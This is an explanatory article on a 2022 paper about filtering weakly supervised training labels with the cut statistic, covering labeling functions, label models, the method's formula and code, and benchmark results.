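# "Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision" by Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag

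## Weak supervision and the choice between more labels and better labels

Weak supervision means training a machine-learning model on cheap labels that may be wrong or missing, instead of having people label each example. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022), Hunter Lang and David Sontag of MIT and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan of Northwestern University argue that people who use weak supervision usually train on too many of these labels. Training a classifier on only a well-chosen subset of the weakly labeled data often makes it more accurate, by up to 19 percentage points on benchmark tasks. This is surprising because more training data normally helps, and because the method ranks the labels to decide which to keep without using any labels known to be correct.

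Labels are the expensive part of many machine-learning projects. To build an X-ray classifier, a hospital needs radiologists to label X-rays, and if it later changes its categories, they have to start again. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) presented software that lets an expert write labeling rules instead. In their user study, subject-matter experts built models 2.8 times faster this way, and predictive performance was on average 45.5% higher than after seven hours of hand labeling.

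### From rules to a trained classifier

In a weak supervision pipeline, people write labeling functions, a label model merges the functions' outputs into one label per example, and an end model trains on those labels.

A labeling function is a simple rule that either labels an example or abstains. Lang and colleagues give two rules for classifying a text as positive or negative. One outputs "positive" if the text contains "good", the other outputs "negative" if it contains "bad", and each abstains otherwise. Abstaining is useful because the presence of a word is often good evidence for a label when its absence is only weak evidence against it. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe an analyst searching television news for interviews with Bernie Sanders. His name in the captions strongly suggests an interview, but its absence means little, since people rarely repeat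 a guest's name after the introduction.

The label model takes all the outputs (called votes) for one example and returns a single pseudolabel or none. The simplest label model is majority vote, which ignores abstentions and returns the most common label among the remaining votes. The four invented film reviews below show how this works.

| Review | True label | "good" rule | "bad" rule | Pseudolabel |
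|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good film with a good cast. | positive | positive | abstains | positive |
| Not good at all. | negative | positive | abstains | positive (wrong) |
| Good acting, but a bad script sinks it. | negative | positive | negative | none (tie) |
| My brother loved it. I left after an hour. | negative | abstains | abstains | none |

The two rules vote for different labels on the review with the bad script. The table follows the Snorkel paper, where a tied vote produces no label, so this review gets none. The review about the brother contains neither keyword, so it gets no label either.

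Majority vote gives a careless rule the same weight as a careful one, and most research on label models has tried to do better. Besides majority vote, Lang and colleagues tested four:

- Dawid-Skene, a method from 1979 for measuring the error rates of human observers, alternates between guessing the true labels and re-estimating how accurate each labeler is.
- Data programming, the method behind Snorkel, comes from Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*. It fits a probability model in which each rule has its own chance of voting and its own chance of being right, and it can allow for rules that depend on one another.
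- MeTaL, from Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, recovers the accuracies from rates of agreement and disagreement by filling in the unobserved part of a matrix.
- FlyingSquid, the system of Fu and colleagues, takes the rules three at a time and solves for their accuracies with a direct formula.

It may seem odd that anyone can estimate a rule's accuracy without knowing a single true label. FlyingSquid's formula shows how it works. Write each vote as +1 or −1, and rescale a rule's accuracy $p$ to $a = 2p - 1$, so that a coin flip scores 0 and a perfect rule scores 1. If two rules make their errors independently once the true label is fixed, the average product of their votes equals $a_1 a_2$, and anyone can compute that average from the votes alone. Three rules give three such products, and therefore

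$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3}}.$$

Suppose that rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $a_1$ is 0.8 and rule 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rule 2 and 70% for rule 3. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce exactly the same agreement, so the method also has to assume that the rules are better than chance on average.)

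The weak point is the assumption that the rules are independent. Ratner and colleagues' Snorkel paper gives an example with ten rules. Five always vote identically and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the five identical rules at 100% and that of the five good rules at 50%.

Ratner and colleagues measured an average gain of 6.8 points over majority vote for the label model MeTaL on three tasks. In *WRENCH*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) compared more than 120 combinations of methods on 22 datasets, and no combination won consistently. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) conclude from the empirical record, in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that most label models fail to beat majority vote by a significant margin once the end model has trained.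 If that is right, better ways of combining votes would add little, and it makes sense to ask which of the resulting pseudolabels to include in the training set.

The last stage is ordinary supervised learning. The end model, often a pretrained language model such as BERT, adjusts itself to disagree with the pseudolabels as rarely as possible:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal T|} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq \hat Y(x_i)\right]$$

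Here $\mathcal T$ is the set of examples that have a pseudolabel, $\hat Y(x_i)$ is the pseudolabel of example $x_i$, and $\mathcal F$ is the family of classifiers to choose from. In practice, training replaces this count of disagreements with a smoother substitute.

Weak supervision trains an end model, even though the rules already produce labels, because the rules don't cover every example. The end model can learn other words that tend to appear alongside "good" and use them where "good" is missing. The Snorkel paper gives an example from a task about chemicals that cause diseases. One sentence reported that myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, appeared as weakness after a patient received magnesium. All 33 labeling functions abstained on the pair of magnesium and myasthenia gravis, but a neural network trained on Snorkel's labels correctly marked it as a causal link.

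### Coverage and precision

Coverage is the share of all examples that have a pseudolabel, $P(\hat Y \neq \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means "no label". Precision is the share of pseudolabels that are correct, $P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat Y \neq \varnothing)$, where $Y$ is the true label. In the table, two of the four reviews have a pseudolabel, so coverage is 50%. One of those two pseudolabels is correct, so precision is also 50%.

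If the "good" rule abstains whenever the text also contains "not", the wrong label disappears, so coverage falls to 25% and precision rises to 100%. Adding a rule to the original set that "loved" means positive would instead label the last review and raise coverage to 75%. That label would be wrong, because the brother loved the film and the reviewer did not, so precision would drop to a third.

A rule that labels more examples has to rely on weaker evidence, so there is a real tradeoff between the number of labels and their accuracy, though it is less neat than the invented reviews suggest. Ratner and colleagues' data programming paper describes two such rules for finding links between genes and diseases in scientific text. One looks up known links in a database and labels a few examples with relatively high accuracy, while the other uses a rough heuristic and labels many more with lower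 accuracy.

Coverage and precision conflict within a single task, once the rules have covered the easy cases. The tradeoff is less clear across tasks, because some tasks are easier to write rules for. In WRENCH, 73 rules for spotting spam text messages together cover only 41% of the messages, with an average accuracy of 97%. For a chemistry task with ten possible labels, 26 rules cover 86% of the examples with an average accuracy of 47%. But 164 rules for classifying relations in web text cover every example with an average accuracy of 98%. These accuracies are averages over individual rules, so the precision of the merged pseudolabels can differ.

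Giving up coverage for precision removes correct labels from the end model's training set along with wrong ones. Suppose 8,000 pseudolabels have a precision of 75%, so 6,000 are right and 2,000 are wrong. If a filter keeps half of them and that half has a precision of 90%, the training set now holds 3,600 right labels and 400 wrong ones. The filter has removed 1,600 wrong labels and 2,400 right ones. Whether this improves the end model depends on how much a wrong label harms it compared with how much a right one helps, which these counts don't show.

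According to Lang and colleagues, standard systems before 2022, such as Snorkel, MeTaL and FlyingSquid, trained the end model on every covered example. This is sensible in that the end model learns to predict pseudolabels better when it sees more of them. But the goal is to predict true labels, and training on a smaller set with fewer errors may work better for that.

Snorkel had a partial safeguard. Its label model outputs a probability, and training takes this into account, so an example with a 55% chance of being positive influences the model less than one with a 95% chance. This helps when the rules disagree about a review, but not with "Not good at all", where no rule disagrees.

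### Weak labels from language models

Hand-written keyword rules are now one of several sources of weak labels, and much recent work uses language models. Some projects have the model label the data directly. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), for example, trains a student classifier on a language model's annotations. Others have the model write the rules, as *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) does by prompting code-generating models for labeling functions. Older label models are still used to combine labels from these new sources. In *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025), a study of erosion channels, several vision-language models vote on each location and Snorkel merges the votes. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026), one model proposes candidate labels and a frontier language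 model judges each in context, instead of the labels being merged. There is still a trade-off between coverage and precision. When *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write labeling functions, they covered more examples than the existing ones but were generally less precise. Selecting a subset of the weak labels also remains useful. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a filter to predict which of a weaker model's labels are correct. A stronger model trained only on the labels that pass does as well as one trained on true labels, and sometimes better.

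### Errors that repeat

The usual theory of learning from bad labels assumes that the labels were correct until some were flipped at random. These errors are fairly harmless when there are many examples. If all 1,000 reviews that contain "not good" are negative and each label is flipped with a probability of 20%, about 800 will still be labeled negative, and a classifier that follows the majority will correctly associate "not good" with negative reviews.

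The "good" rule wrongly labels all 1,000 reviews positive. Because the rule is a fixed function of the text, it makes the same mistake on the same input every time. Collecting another 10,000 such reviews would add 10,000 more wrong labels. Lang and colleagues center their 2024 paper on the fact that, for any given input, the chance of a wrong pseudolabel is either 0 or 1. They make the same point about labels from a weaker language model. Common models of random label noise do not describe these errors.

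An end model can also fit the rules too closely. The 2024 paper considers a classifier whose only input is which words occur in a text. It can match every pseudolabel by putting all its weight on the rules' keywords, but it then repeats all the rules' mistakes and has no basis for a prediction where the keywords are absent. End models built on richer representations of text are often more accurate than the labels they learned from. When those labels come from a weaker model, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

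The pseudolabels have systematic errors, and they also cover an unrepresentative set of examples. With the paper's two rules, every training review contains "good" or "bad", so a review that calls a film "superb" or "tedious" but uses neither keyword never enters the training set. Giving more weight to underrepresented reviews cannot fix this, because reviews like these are missing altogether. Lang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that discarding pseudolabeled examples can skew the sample further, but argued that the full training set already has the same problem. They recommended checking the finished model against correctly labeled data from the whole range of inputs.

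Repeated errors also limit the ways to choose which examples to discard. "A good film with a good cast" and "Not good at all" get identical votes from the two rules, so every label model gives them the same pseudolabel with the same confidence. A filter that uses only the votes has to keep both reviews or drop both. Telling them apart requires information about the texts themselves. The 2022 paper gets this from the cut statistic, a score that compares each example's pseudolabel with the pseudolabels of similar examples.

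## How the cut statistic picks the examples to keep

An example gets a low score on the cut statistic when its pseudolabel agrees with those of similar examples more often than expected by chance. For instance, the "good" rule wrongly labels "Not good at all" positive. The most similar reviews might include "Bad from start to finish" and "A bad, dull film", which the "bad" rule labels negative, and this disagreement suggests that the positive label may be wrong. "A good film with a good cast" received the same votes, but the reviews most similar to it are mostly labeled positive, so it gets a lower, and so better, score.

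Measuring similarity requires a representation φ, which turns each example into a vector. For text, Lang and colleagues take the vector from a pretrained language model such as BERT. BERT adds a marker to the start of every text, and the model's final vector at that marker represents the whole text. Two texts count as similar if their vectors are close together.

### Computing the score

The procedure comes after the label model and before the training of the end model:

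1. Compute φ for every example that has a pseudolabel.
2. Link each example to its K nearest neighbors. Lang and colleagues set K to 20 without tuning it, and in a check on one task every value from 5 to 80 improved the end model.
3. Give each link a weight of 1/(1 + distance), so that closer neighbors count for more.
4. Call a link "cut" if the two examples have different pseudolabels.
5. For each example, add up the weights of its cut links. The total is J.
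6. Work out the mean and standard deviation that J would have if pseudolabels were random draws with no connection to the texts.
7. Subtract this mean from J and divide by the standard deviation. The result is Z.
8. Sort the examples by Z and keep the fraction β with the lowest values.

In symbols, with $N(i)$ for the neighbors of example $i$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight of a link and $p_i$ for the share of all pseudolabels that are the same as example $i$'s own:

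$$J_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} w_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}\left[\hat Y(x_i) \neq \hat Y(x_j)\right], \qquad Z_i = \frac{J_i - (1-p_i)\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j w_{ij}^2}}$$

If labels were assigned independently at random, a neighbor would have a different label with probability $1-p$, so a link of weight $w$ would add $w(1-p)$ to the mean of J and $w^2p(1-p)$ to its variance.

J alone would be a poor score, because an isolated example has distant neighbors and low weights, which make J low even if the example's label differs from every neighbor's. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects this. If all of an example's links have the same weight, the weight cancels out of Z.

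Suppose an example has four neighbors, each at a distance of 1, so each link has a weight of 0.5. The weights sum to 2 and their squares sum to 1. If half of all pseudolabels match the example's own, the mean of J is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5. With no cut links, J is 0 and Z is −2. Z is −1 with one cut link and +1 with three. The table also shows the scores for a rare label and a common one.

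| Cut links (of 4) | J | Z if p = 0.1 | Z if p = 0.5 | Z if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.00 | −2.00 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −4.33 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −2.67 | 0.00 | +2.67 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +4.33 |
| 4 | 2.0 | +0.67 | +2.00 | +6.00 |

### Rare and common labels

An example with a rare label (p = 0.1) scores −1 when three of its four neighbors disagree with it, while an example with a common label (p = 0.9) scores only −0.67 when all four agree. The filter keeps the examples with the lowest scores, so it ranks the rare-label example first despite the much greater disagreement among its neighbors. Lang and colleagues do not give this calculation, but it follows from their formula.

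Z measures agreement relative to chance. If 90% of pseudolabels are the same, four random neighbors all share that label 66% of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence. For a label with a frequency of 10%, an average of only 0.4 out of four random neighbors share it, so even one agreeing neighbor is more than expected by chance. Using more neighbors doesn't remove the effect. With 20 equally distant neighbors, an example with the 10% label and 15 cut links scores −2.24, while an example with the 90% label and no cut links scores −1.49.

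The selected subset can therefore have a quite different mix of labels from the full set. Lang and colleagues warn that subsets can be imbalanced when β is small, and give this as one reason end models trained on very small subsets do worse. They note that if the true class frequencies are known, this can be corrected by ranking the examples separately for each pseudolabel and keeping the right number from each ranking. Their experiments use a single ranking so that the method needs no information about the true labels.

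### Comparison with the label model's confidence

A simpler filter would keep the examples on which the label model is most confident. Lang and colleagues tested this as the entropy score. Entropy measures how evenly a label model spreads its probability over the possible labels:

$$H(x) = -\sum_y \hat P(y \mid x)\log \hat P(y \mid x)$$

With base-2 logarithms, a 95% to 5% split has an entropy of 0.29 and a 55% to 45% split has an entropy of 0.99. The filter keeps the fraction β of examples with the lowest entropy.

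The entropy score works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that labels with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Majority vote is poorly calibrated. If its confidence is the share of votes for the winning label, a review with a single vote gets 100%, while a review on which seven of eight rules agree gets 88%. The entropy score would keep the first review and might drop the second. The cut statistic doesn't use these probabilities, so it also works with label models that output only a label.

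Lang and colleagues compared the two filters on the Yelp dataset from the WRENCH benchmark. It has 30,400 training reviews, seven keyword rules and an existing sentiment model that serves as an eighth rule. Neither filter uses the dataset's true labels for the training reviews, but the researchers used those labels to measure the precision of each selected subset. They varied β from 10% to 100% and used BERT as φ. The cut statistic selected more precise subsets than the entropy score for all five label models, and its advantage was especially clear for majority vote.

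Filtering improved the end model on most benchmark tasks, but a more precise subset does not guarantee a better end model. The end model may use the same BERT representation as the filter, so it might learn to correct the same mistakes without filtering. In that case, filtering would add nothing.

### Discarding or relabeling

If most of an example's neighbors disagree with its pseudolabel, one could replace the pseudolabel with the neighbors' majority label instead of discarding the example, which would keep the training set at full size.

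But the neighbors may be mislabeled too. Lang and colleagues show this in a diagram of two classes separated by a straight line. The pseudolabels are always right far from the line but mostly wrong close to it, as might happen if the rules fail on hard cases. Examples near the line have many mislabeled neighbors, so relabeling them by a vote of their four nearest neighbors makes the training set less accurate overall. Discarding examples with many cut links removes the error-prone region, and the remaining labels in the diagram are all correct.

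Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag also tried relabeling on the Yelp reviews. They took the examples with the highest Z, replaced each pseudolabel with the majority label of its neighbors, and repeated this for different shares of the dataset. Relabeling mostly failed to improve the training set's accuracy.

Discarding is the more cautious choice because it never creates a new wrong label. But it loses some correct labels, and it looks better in the diagram because the errors there are exactly where neighbors are least reliable. Relabeling would do better if errors were isolated among correct labels. Lang and colleagues also cite work by Mayee Chen and others that used neighbors to label examples on which every rule had abstained. That can help if most of these examples are closer to correct pseudolabels than to wrong ones.

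### Earlier uses of the statistic

Fabrice Muhlenbach, Stéphane Lallich and Djamel Zighed introduced the cut statistic in 2004 to find mislabeled examples in a training set. Li and Zhou (2005) applied it to labels that come from a model in *SETRED*, a form of self-training. In self-training, a classifier starts with a few correctly labeled examples, labels the new ones it is most confident about, and trains again on the larger set. Its early mistakes stay in the training set and can lead to more. Li and Zhou therefore checked new labels between rounds by computing the same J, mean and variance, and accepted a label only if J was significantly lower than expected by chance. Like Lang and colleagues, they discarded suspect examples instead of relabeling them, to avoid adding new errors.

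Li and Zhou used a fixed threshold to accept examples, while the 2022 method of Lang and colleagues keeps a fixed share of them. Li and Zhou also used a different graph, which links two examples unless a third is closer to both of them than they are to each other.

SETRED had a lower average error than ordinary self-training on nine of ten small datasets. The exception was a hepatitis dataset in which the rarer class made up about 21% of examples. Ordinary self-training reduced the error from 18.6% to 15.7%, but SETRED raised it to 20.8%. Li and Zhou suggest that the check rejected correctly labeled examples of the rare class because they had too few neighbors of the same class. The formula allows examples with rare labels more neighbors with a different label, but this doesn't help an example whose neighbors all belong to the other class. Uneven classes can therefore lead the method to keep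 too many or too few examples of the rare class, depending on how the examples lie in the representation.

The cut statistic was next used in co-training, in which two classifiers look at different information about the same examples and label examples for each other. *CoTrade* (Zhang and Zhou, 2011) used it to estimate which labels were reliable enough to pass on. *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (Lang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) paired a large language model with a smaller one, DeBERTa. One of the large models it used, T0, scored 68.9% on the test set of a task about whether one sentence follows from another. In the first round of co-training, the cut statistic selected half of T0's pseudolabels on the training set, and 90% of those were correct.

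These methods all repeat the selection over several rounds. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* applies it once, to pseudolabels that usually come from hand-written rules, and then trains the end model as usual. The paper's contribution is to combine the statistic, which is nearly two decades older, with modern pretrained representations and test the combination widely. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent related filter in *A robust self-training algorithm based on relative node graph*.

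### What the neighbors have to be like

The cut statistic works only if examples that are close together in φ usually have the same true label. If φ grouped reviews by length instead of by opinion, the neighbors of a correctly labeled review would be a random mixture, and Z would be a poor indicator of whether its label was right. Lang and colleagues list the need for a good representation as a limitation of the method. The co-training paper applied the same principle. It ranked GPT-3's labels by the model's confidence because GPT-3's internal vectors were not available, and it used the cut statistic only for DeBERTa's labels because DeBERTa already had a good measure of distance between texts.

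Even with a good representation, the cut statistic cannot catch every error. If φ places the 1,000 mislabeled "not good" reviews close together, each has 20 neighbors with the same wrong label, so it has no cut links and gets an excellent score. The filter can catch a repeated error only where similar examples have different pseudolabels, for instance because another rule labeled them correctly.

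The filter also tends to prefer easy examples, since hard ones often lie near the boundary between classes, where neighbors disagree. The method doesn't relabel the examples it keeps, and a hard example's pseudolabel is more likely to be wrong than an easy one's. *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) studies a different problem, in which an imperfect model chooses which unlabeled examples to label. Hard examples are worth choosing there because they will get new labels. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon found that favoring the examples about which a model is most uncertain often works well, although easier examples were the better choice in some cases with high-dimensional data.

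### The code and its cost

Lang and colleagues released an implementation that adds two lines of code to an existing pipeline, one to import the selection function and one to call it. The function, in *cutstat.py*, is short but differs from the formula in a few ways.

The paper defines two examples as neighbors if either is among the other's K nearest, so an example can have more than K links. The code uses only each example's own list of nearest neighbors, and Lang and colleagues report that this makes no difference to performance. The list also includes the example itself, because its distance to itself is zero. With K = 20, each example therefore has 19 links to other examples and one to itself, which has a weight of 1 and is never cut.

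The extra link changes some scores more than others. Adding it to the four-neighbor calculation moves the score from −1 to −2.83 for the rare label with three cut links, and from −0.67 to −0.71 for the common label with none. The advantage of rare labels grows, at least in this small case. The extra link also has more influence when the real neighbors are far away, because their weights shrink while its own stays at 1. It can then make a score worse. For example, with p = 0.5 and 19 agreeing neighbors that each have a weight of 0.1, Z rises from −4.36 to −2.66. A small bug also keeps K at 20 unless the user calls the inner function directly, because the outer function accepts a value for K but doesn't pass it on.

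Large datasets are a bigger practical problem. The code computes the distance between every pair of examples, sorts all the distances, and builds another full table showing which pairs have different labels. For the 1,586 training comments in WRENCH's YouTube spam dataset, these tables take up about 50 megabytes. WRENCH's AGNews dataset has 96,000 training articles, and if all of them had pseudolabels, the tables would need about 184 gigabytes.

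Running time grows in the same way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast semi-supervised self-training algorithm based on data editing*, note that leading methods for filtering self-training labels take time at least proportional to the square of the number of examples. But the cut statistic needs only the 20 nearest neighbors of each example, so processing the examples in batches would avoid storing the full tables, and an approximate nearest-neighbor search would avoid most of the comparisons.

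## What the experiments found

Lang and colleagues tested whether an end model that starts from the same representation as the filter can correct wrong pseudolabels without help. They trained end models with and without selection on seven text datasets from the WRENCH benchmark. Selection improved accuracy in 61 of 70 combinations of dataset, label model and end model, and the mean gain across all 70 was 3.65 percentage points, so the end models of 2022 evidently did not make all these corrections by themselves.

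### The main test

Lang and colleagues tested each dataset with all five label models and two end models, BERT and the closely related RoBERTa. Both end models were standard in 2022 and are far smaller than current language models. The filter used the same representation as the end model, and the researchers ran each combination from five random starts.

Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag first tuned the learning rate, batch size and other settings with β = 1, which keeps every pseudolabel. With those settings fixed, they tried ten values of β from 0.1 to 1. For each combination, they chose the β with the best accuracy on a validation set, which contains correctly labeled examples that are in neither the training set nor the test set.

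The table averages their results for each dataset over the ten combinations of label model and end model.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Mean gain (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | relations in web text | 1,749 | 8.9 | 0.0 to 19.1 |
| TREC | types of question | 4,965 | 6.0 | 2.7 to 14.3 |
| Yelp | sentiment of reviews | 30,400 | 4.5 | 0.6 to 11.7 |
| ChemProt | chemical relations | 12,861 | 3.0 | 0.0 to 7.3 |
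| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 1.8 | −0.3 to 3.5 |
| YouTube | spam comments | 1,586 | 0.7 | −1.0 to 2.3 |
| AGNews | news topics | 96,000 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.7 |

SemEval and TREC account for more than half of the total gain. Without them, the mean gain falls to 2.1 points. The largest gain was on SemEval with data programming and BERT, where accuracy rose from 71.97% to 91.07%.

Selection reduced accuracy in seven combinations, never by much more than a percentage point. On IMDb with majority vote and RoBERTa, for example, accuracy fell from 86.99% to 86.69%, which is less than the typical variation between random starts. Because β = 1 was one of the options, a loss could occur only when the best β on the validation set was not the best on the test set. Some of the 61 gains are just as small, such as the rise from 57.44% to 57.47% on ChemProt with majority vote and BERT.

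The two remaining combinations were ties. On SemEval with FlyingSquid's pseudolabels, both end models scored exactly 31.83% with and without selection, and the score never varied between random starts. This would happen if the end models gave every sentence the same label. Selection can only choose among existing pseudolabels, so it can't help much when nearly all of them are bad.

One of the larger gains may be partly due to a weak baseline. On SemEval with MeTaL and RoBERTa, selection raised accuracy from 59.53% to 66.70%, but the original WRENCH result for the same combination without selection was 70.73%. Most of the RoBERTa baselines were much closer to the original WRENCH results.

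### Subsets that are too small

Lang and colleagues plotted accuracy against β for TREC and SemEval, using majority vote and Dawid-Skene. Accuracy was highest at intermediate values of β. The end model did worse with very small subsets than with all the pseudolabels.

One reason is that the end model overfits when it has few examples. SemEval has nine relation types and 1,749 training sentences, so a β of 10% leaves about 175 sentences, or 19 per type if the types are equally common. The other reason is that a single ranking can produce an uneven mix of labels.

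The number of neighbors, K, had less effect. On TREC with majority vote and RoBERTa, accuracy was 67.60% without selection, 76.92% with K = 5, 72.92% with the default K = 20 and 72.16% with K = 80. The best β was 40% for every K tested. Since K = 5 did better than the default here, tuning K as well might have produced larger gains.

### Changing the representation

The filter and the end model can use different representations. Lang and colleagues tested this on CDR, a dataset of biomedical abstracts, using majority vote to combine the weak labels and ordinary BERT as the end model. They measured F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and produces few false positives. F1 was 58.20 without selection, 59.63 when the filter also used ordinary BERT, and 61.14 when the filter used BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text. They used BioBERT only to choose the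 training examples, so this gain came from a better subset.

Selection can help much more when it uses a representation that already suits the task. On IMDb with majority vote and BERT, selection raised accuracy from 78.32% to 81.86%. When the filter instead used a BERT model trained on human sentiment labels from another set of film reviews, accuracy reached 87.22%. But those human labels are outside information about the same task. Lang and colleagues don't report how well that sentiment model alone classifies IMDb reviews, so it is hard to tell how much selection adds beyond that model's own accuracy.

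Selection also helped on data other than text. The task in the Census dataset is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with each person represented by 13 hand-made features. F1 rose for all five label models, for example from 50.71 to 57.98 with majority vote. It also rose for all five on Basketball, a dataset of video frames, but the scores varied so much between random starts that most of those gains are uncertain.

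### Comparison with repeated training

With subset selection, Lang and colleagues train the end model once and ignore examples without a pseudolabel. COSINE, a leading method at the time, starts from the pseudolabels and runs several rounds of self-training, which also use examples that no rule covered.

COSINE was more accurate in 44 of the 70 combinations and selection in 24, with two ties. On IMDb with Dawid-Skene and BERT, COSINE scored 91.54% and selection 80.22%. On SemEval with majority vote and BERT, selection scored 92.47% and COSINE 86.80%. The COSINE figures came from the WRENCH paper, so small differences may be due to differences in setup. Selection is much simpler, but COSINE is usually the better choice if only accuracy matters.

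Lang and colleagues also combined the cut statistic with ASTRA, a repeated-training method that starts with a few true labels in addition to the rules. They used the statistic in each round, beginning with β = 60% and raising β as training went on. This improved five of six results. With the smallest set of true labels, accuracy on SemEval rose from 82.70% to 91.10%. The exception was TREC with the largest set, where accuracy fell from 85.72% to 84.52%.

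### An independent test

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Impacts of Semi-supervised Learning for Programmatic Weak Supervision*, also found that selection with the cut statistic improved results, though the size of the gain depended on the setup. They used eight datasets, including six from the 2022 test but not SemEval, which had shown the largest gains. With majority vote and RoBERTa, selection improved all six shared datasets by an average of 2.5 points, close to the 2.4 points in the 2022 results. With a label model based on MeTaL, the average gain was only 1.7 points, compared with 4.2 in 2022.

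Their results also suggest that a simpler filter is often good enough. They compared the cut statistic with a threshold on the label model's confidence, combining each filter with the other training techniques that suited it best. The threshold did about as well on five of six datasets. On the sixth, ChemProt, the cut statistic was clearly better, by 60.5% to 59.3%. The cut statistic also tended to do better with majority vote, whose confidence is unreliable.

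Li and colleagues also had more success with relabeling than the 2022 paper. They used the partly trained end model to relabel its training examples, rather than using the neighbors' labels. On the six shared datasets, average accuracy was 80.5% with neither technique, 82.6% with filtering, 82.5% with relabeling and 84.1% with both. Training on true labels gave 94.3%, so using both techniques still left most of the accuracy loss from wrong pseudolabels.

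Examples without a usable pseudolabel can still be useful for training. In Spouse, a task about finding married couples in text, the rules cover only 26% of the training examples, so discarding more labels does little about the main problem, the shortage of labels. Filtering alone gave an F1 of 26.3, but filtering combined with techniques that learn from unlabeled examples gave 52.9.

### The need for true labels

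Choosing β on a validation set requires true labels, which weak supervision is supposed to avoid. The validation sets in the main test contained more than 2,500 examples on average. Lang and colleagues therefore repeated the majority vote experiments with 100 randomly chosen validation examples, which they used to choose β and decide when to stop training.

The average gain from selection was 2.9 points with 100 validation examples and 2.8 with the full validation sets. Selection helped in 10 of 14 cases. With BERT, it raised accuracy on TREC from 65.33% to 74.50% but lowered it on ChemProt from 54.99% to 54.40%.

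For users with no validation data, Lang and colleagues suggest a β of 60%, which gave a median gain of 1.7 points across the 70 combinations. They picked this value because it had the best median on these same datasets, so the gain on a new task could be smaller.

Anyone who has 100 true labels could also train on them directly. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared this alternative with five weak supervision methods, including COSINE but not the cut statistic, on eight WRENCH datasets. In almost all cases, a model trained only on the true validation labels beat all five methods. With only ten labels per class, one way of training on them directly was already more accurate than COSINE on three of four text classification tasks. Without true validation labels, the weak supervision methods barely improved on the pseudolabels they had learned from.

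The 100-example test has a serious problem, which is that its labels might have been more useful for training than for choosing β, since they amount to 50 per class on IMDb, about 17 on TREC and 10 on ChemProt. Lang and colleagues did not compare the two uses.

*Stronger Than You Think* replied that the WRENCH tasks are too easy to show the value of weak supervision. It confirmed that fewer than 200 true labels matched weak supervision on four of six WRENCH tasks. But on two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and Amazon reviews into 31, matching it took more than 1,000 true labels. With 77 types, 1,000 labels is only about 13 per type. In these comparisons, the weakly supervised models could also be trained on the true labels after the pseudolabels. That seems a better use of a small labeled set than validation alone, and a user could still filter the pseudolabels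 first.

### Filtering labels made by language models

Recent work applies the same idea to weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger student model learns from a weaker teacher's labels. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) filtered out labels the teacher was uncertain about and found that this improved the student, even with little data.

*Trust Functions* compared several filters in 2026. Its own filter is a small network that takes the teacher's internal vectors as input. Like the cut statistic, it uses a representation instead of the teacher's stated confidence, but it has to be trained on correctly labeled examples, which can come from a different dataset. The table shows two students' average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Each student's teacher was the smallest model in its family, with about 1 billion parameters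 for OLMo2 and 0.6 billion for Qwen3.

| Student's training data | OLMo2, 13 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random selection of teacher's labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labels with high teacher confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Labels on which two teachers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Labels chosen by the trained filter | 80.9% | 87.1% |
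| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

For the OLMo2 student, the trained filter recovered nearly all the benefit of true labels, while selecting by confidence was little better than selecting at random. The Qwen3 student learned well even from randomly selected labels, so no filter could add much. The comparison did not include the cut statistic. The trained filter also became less reliable when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

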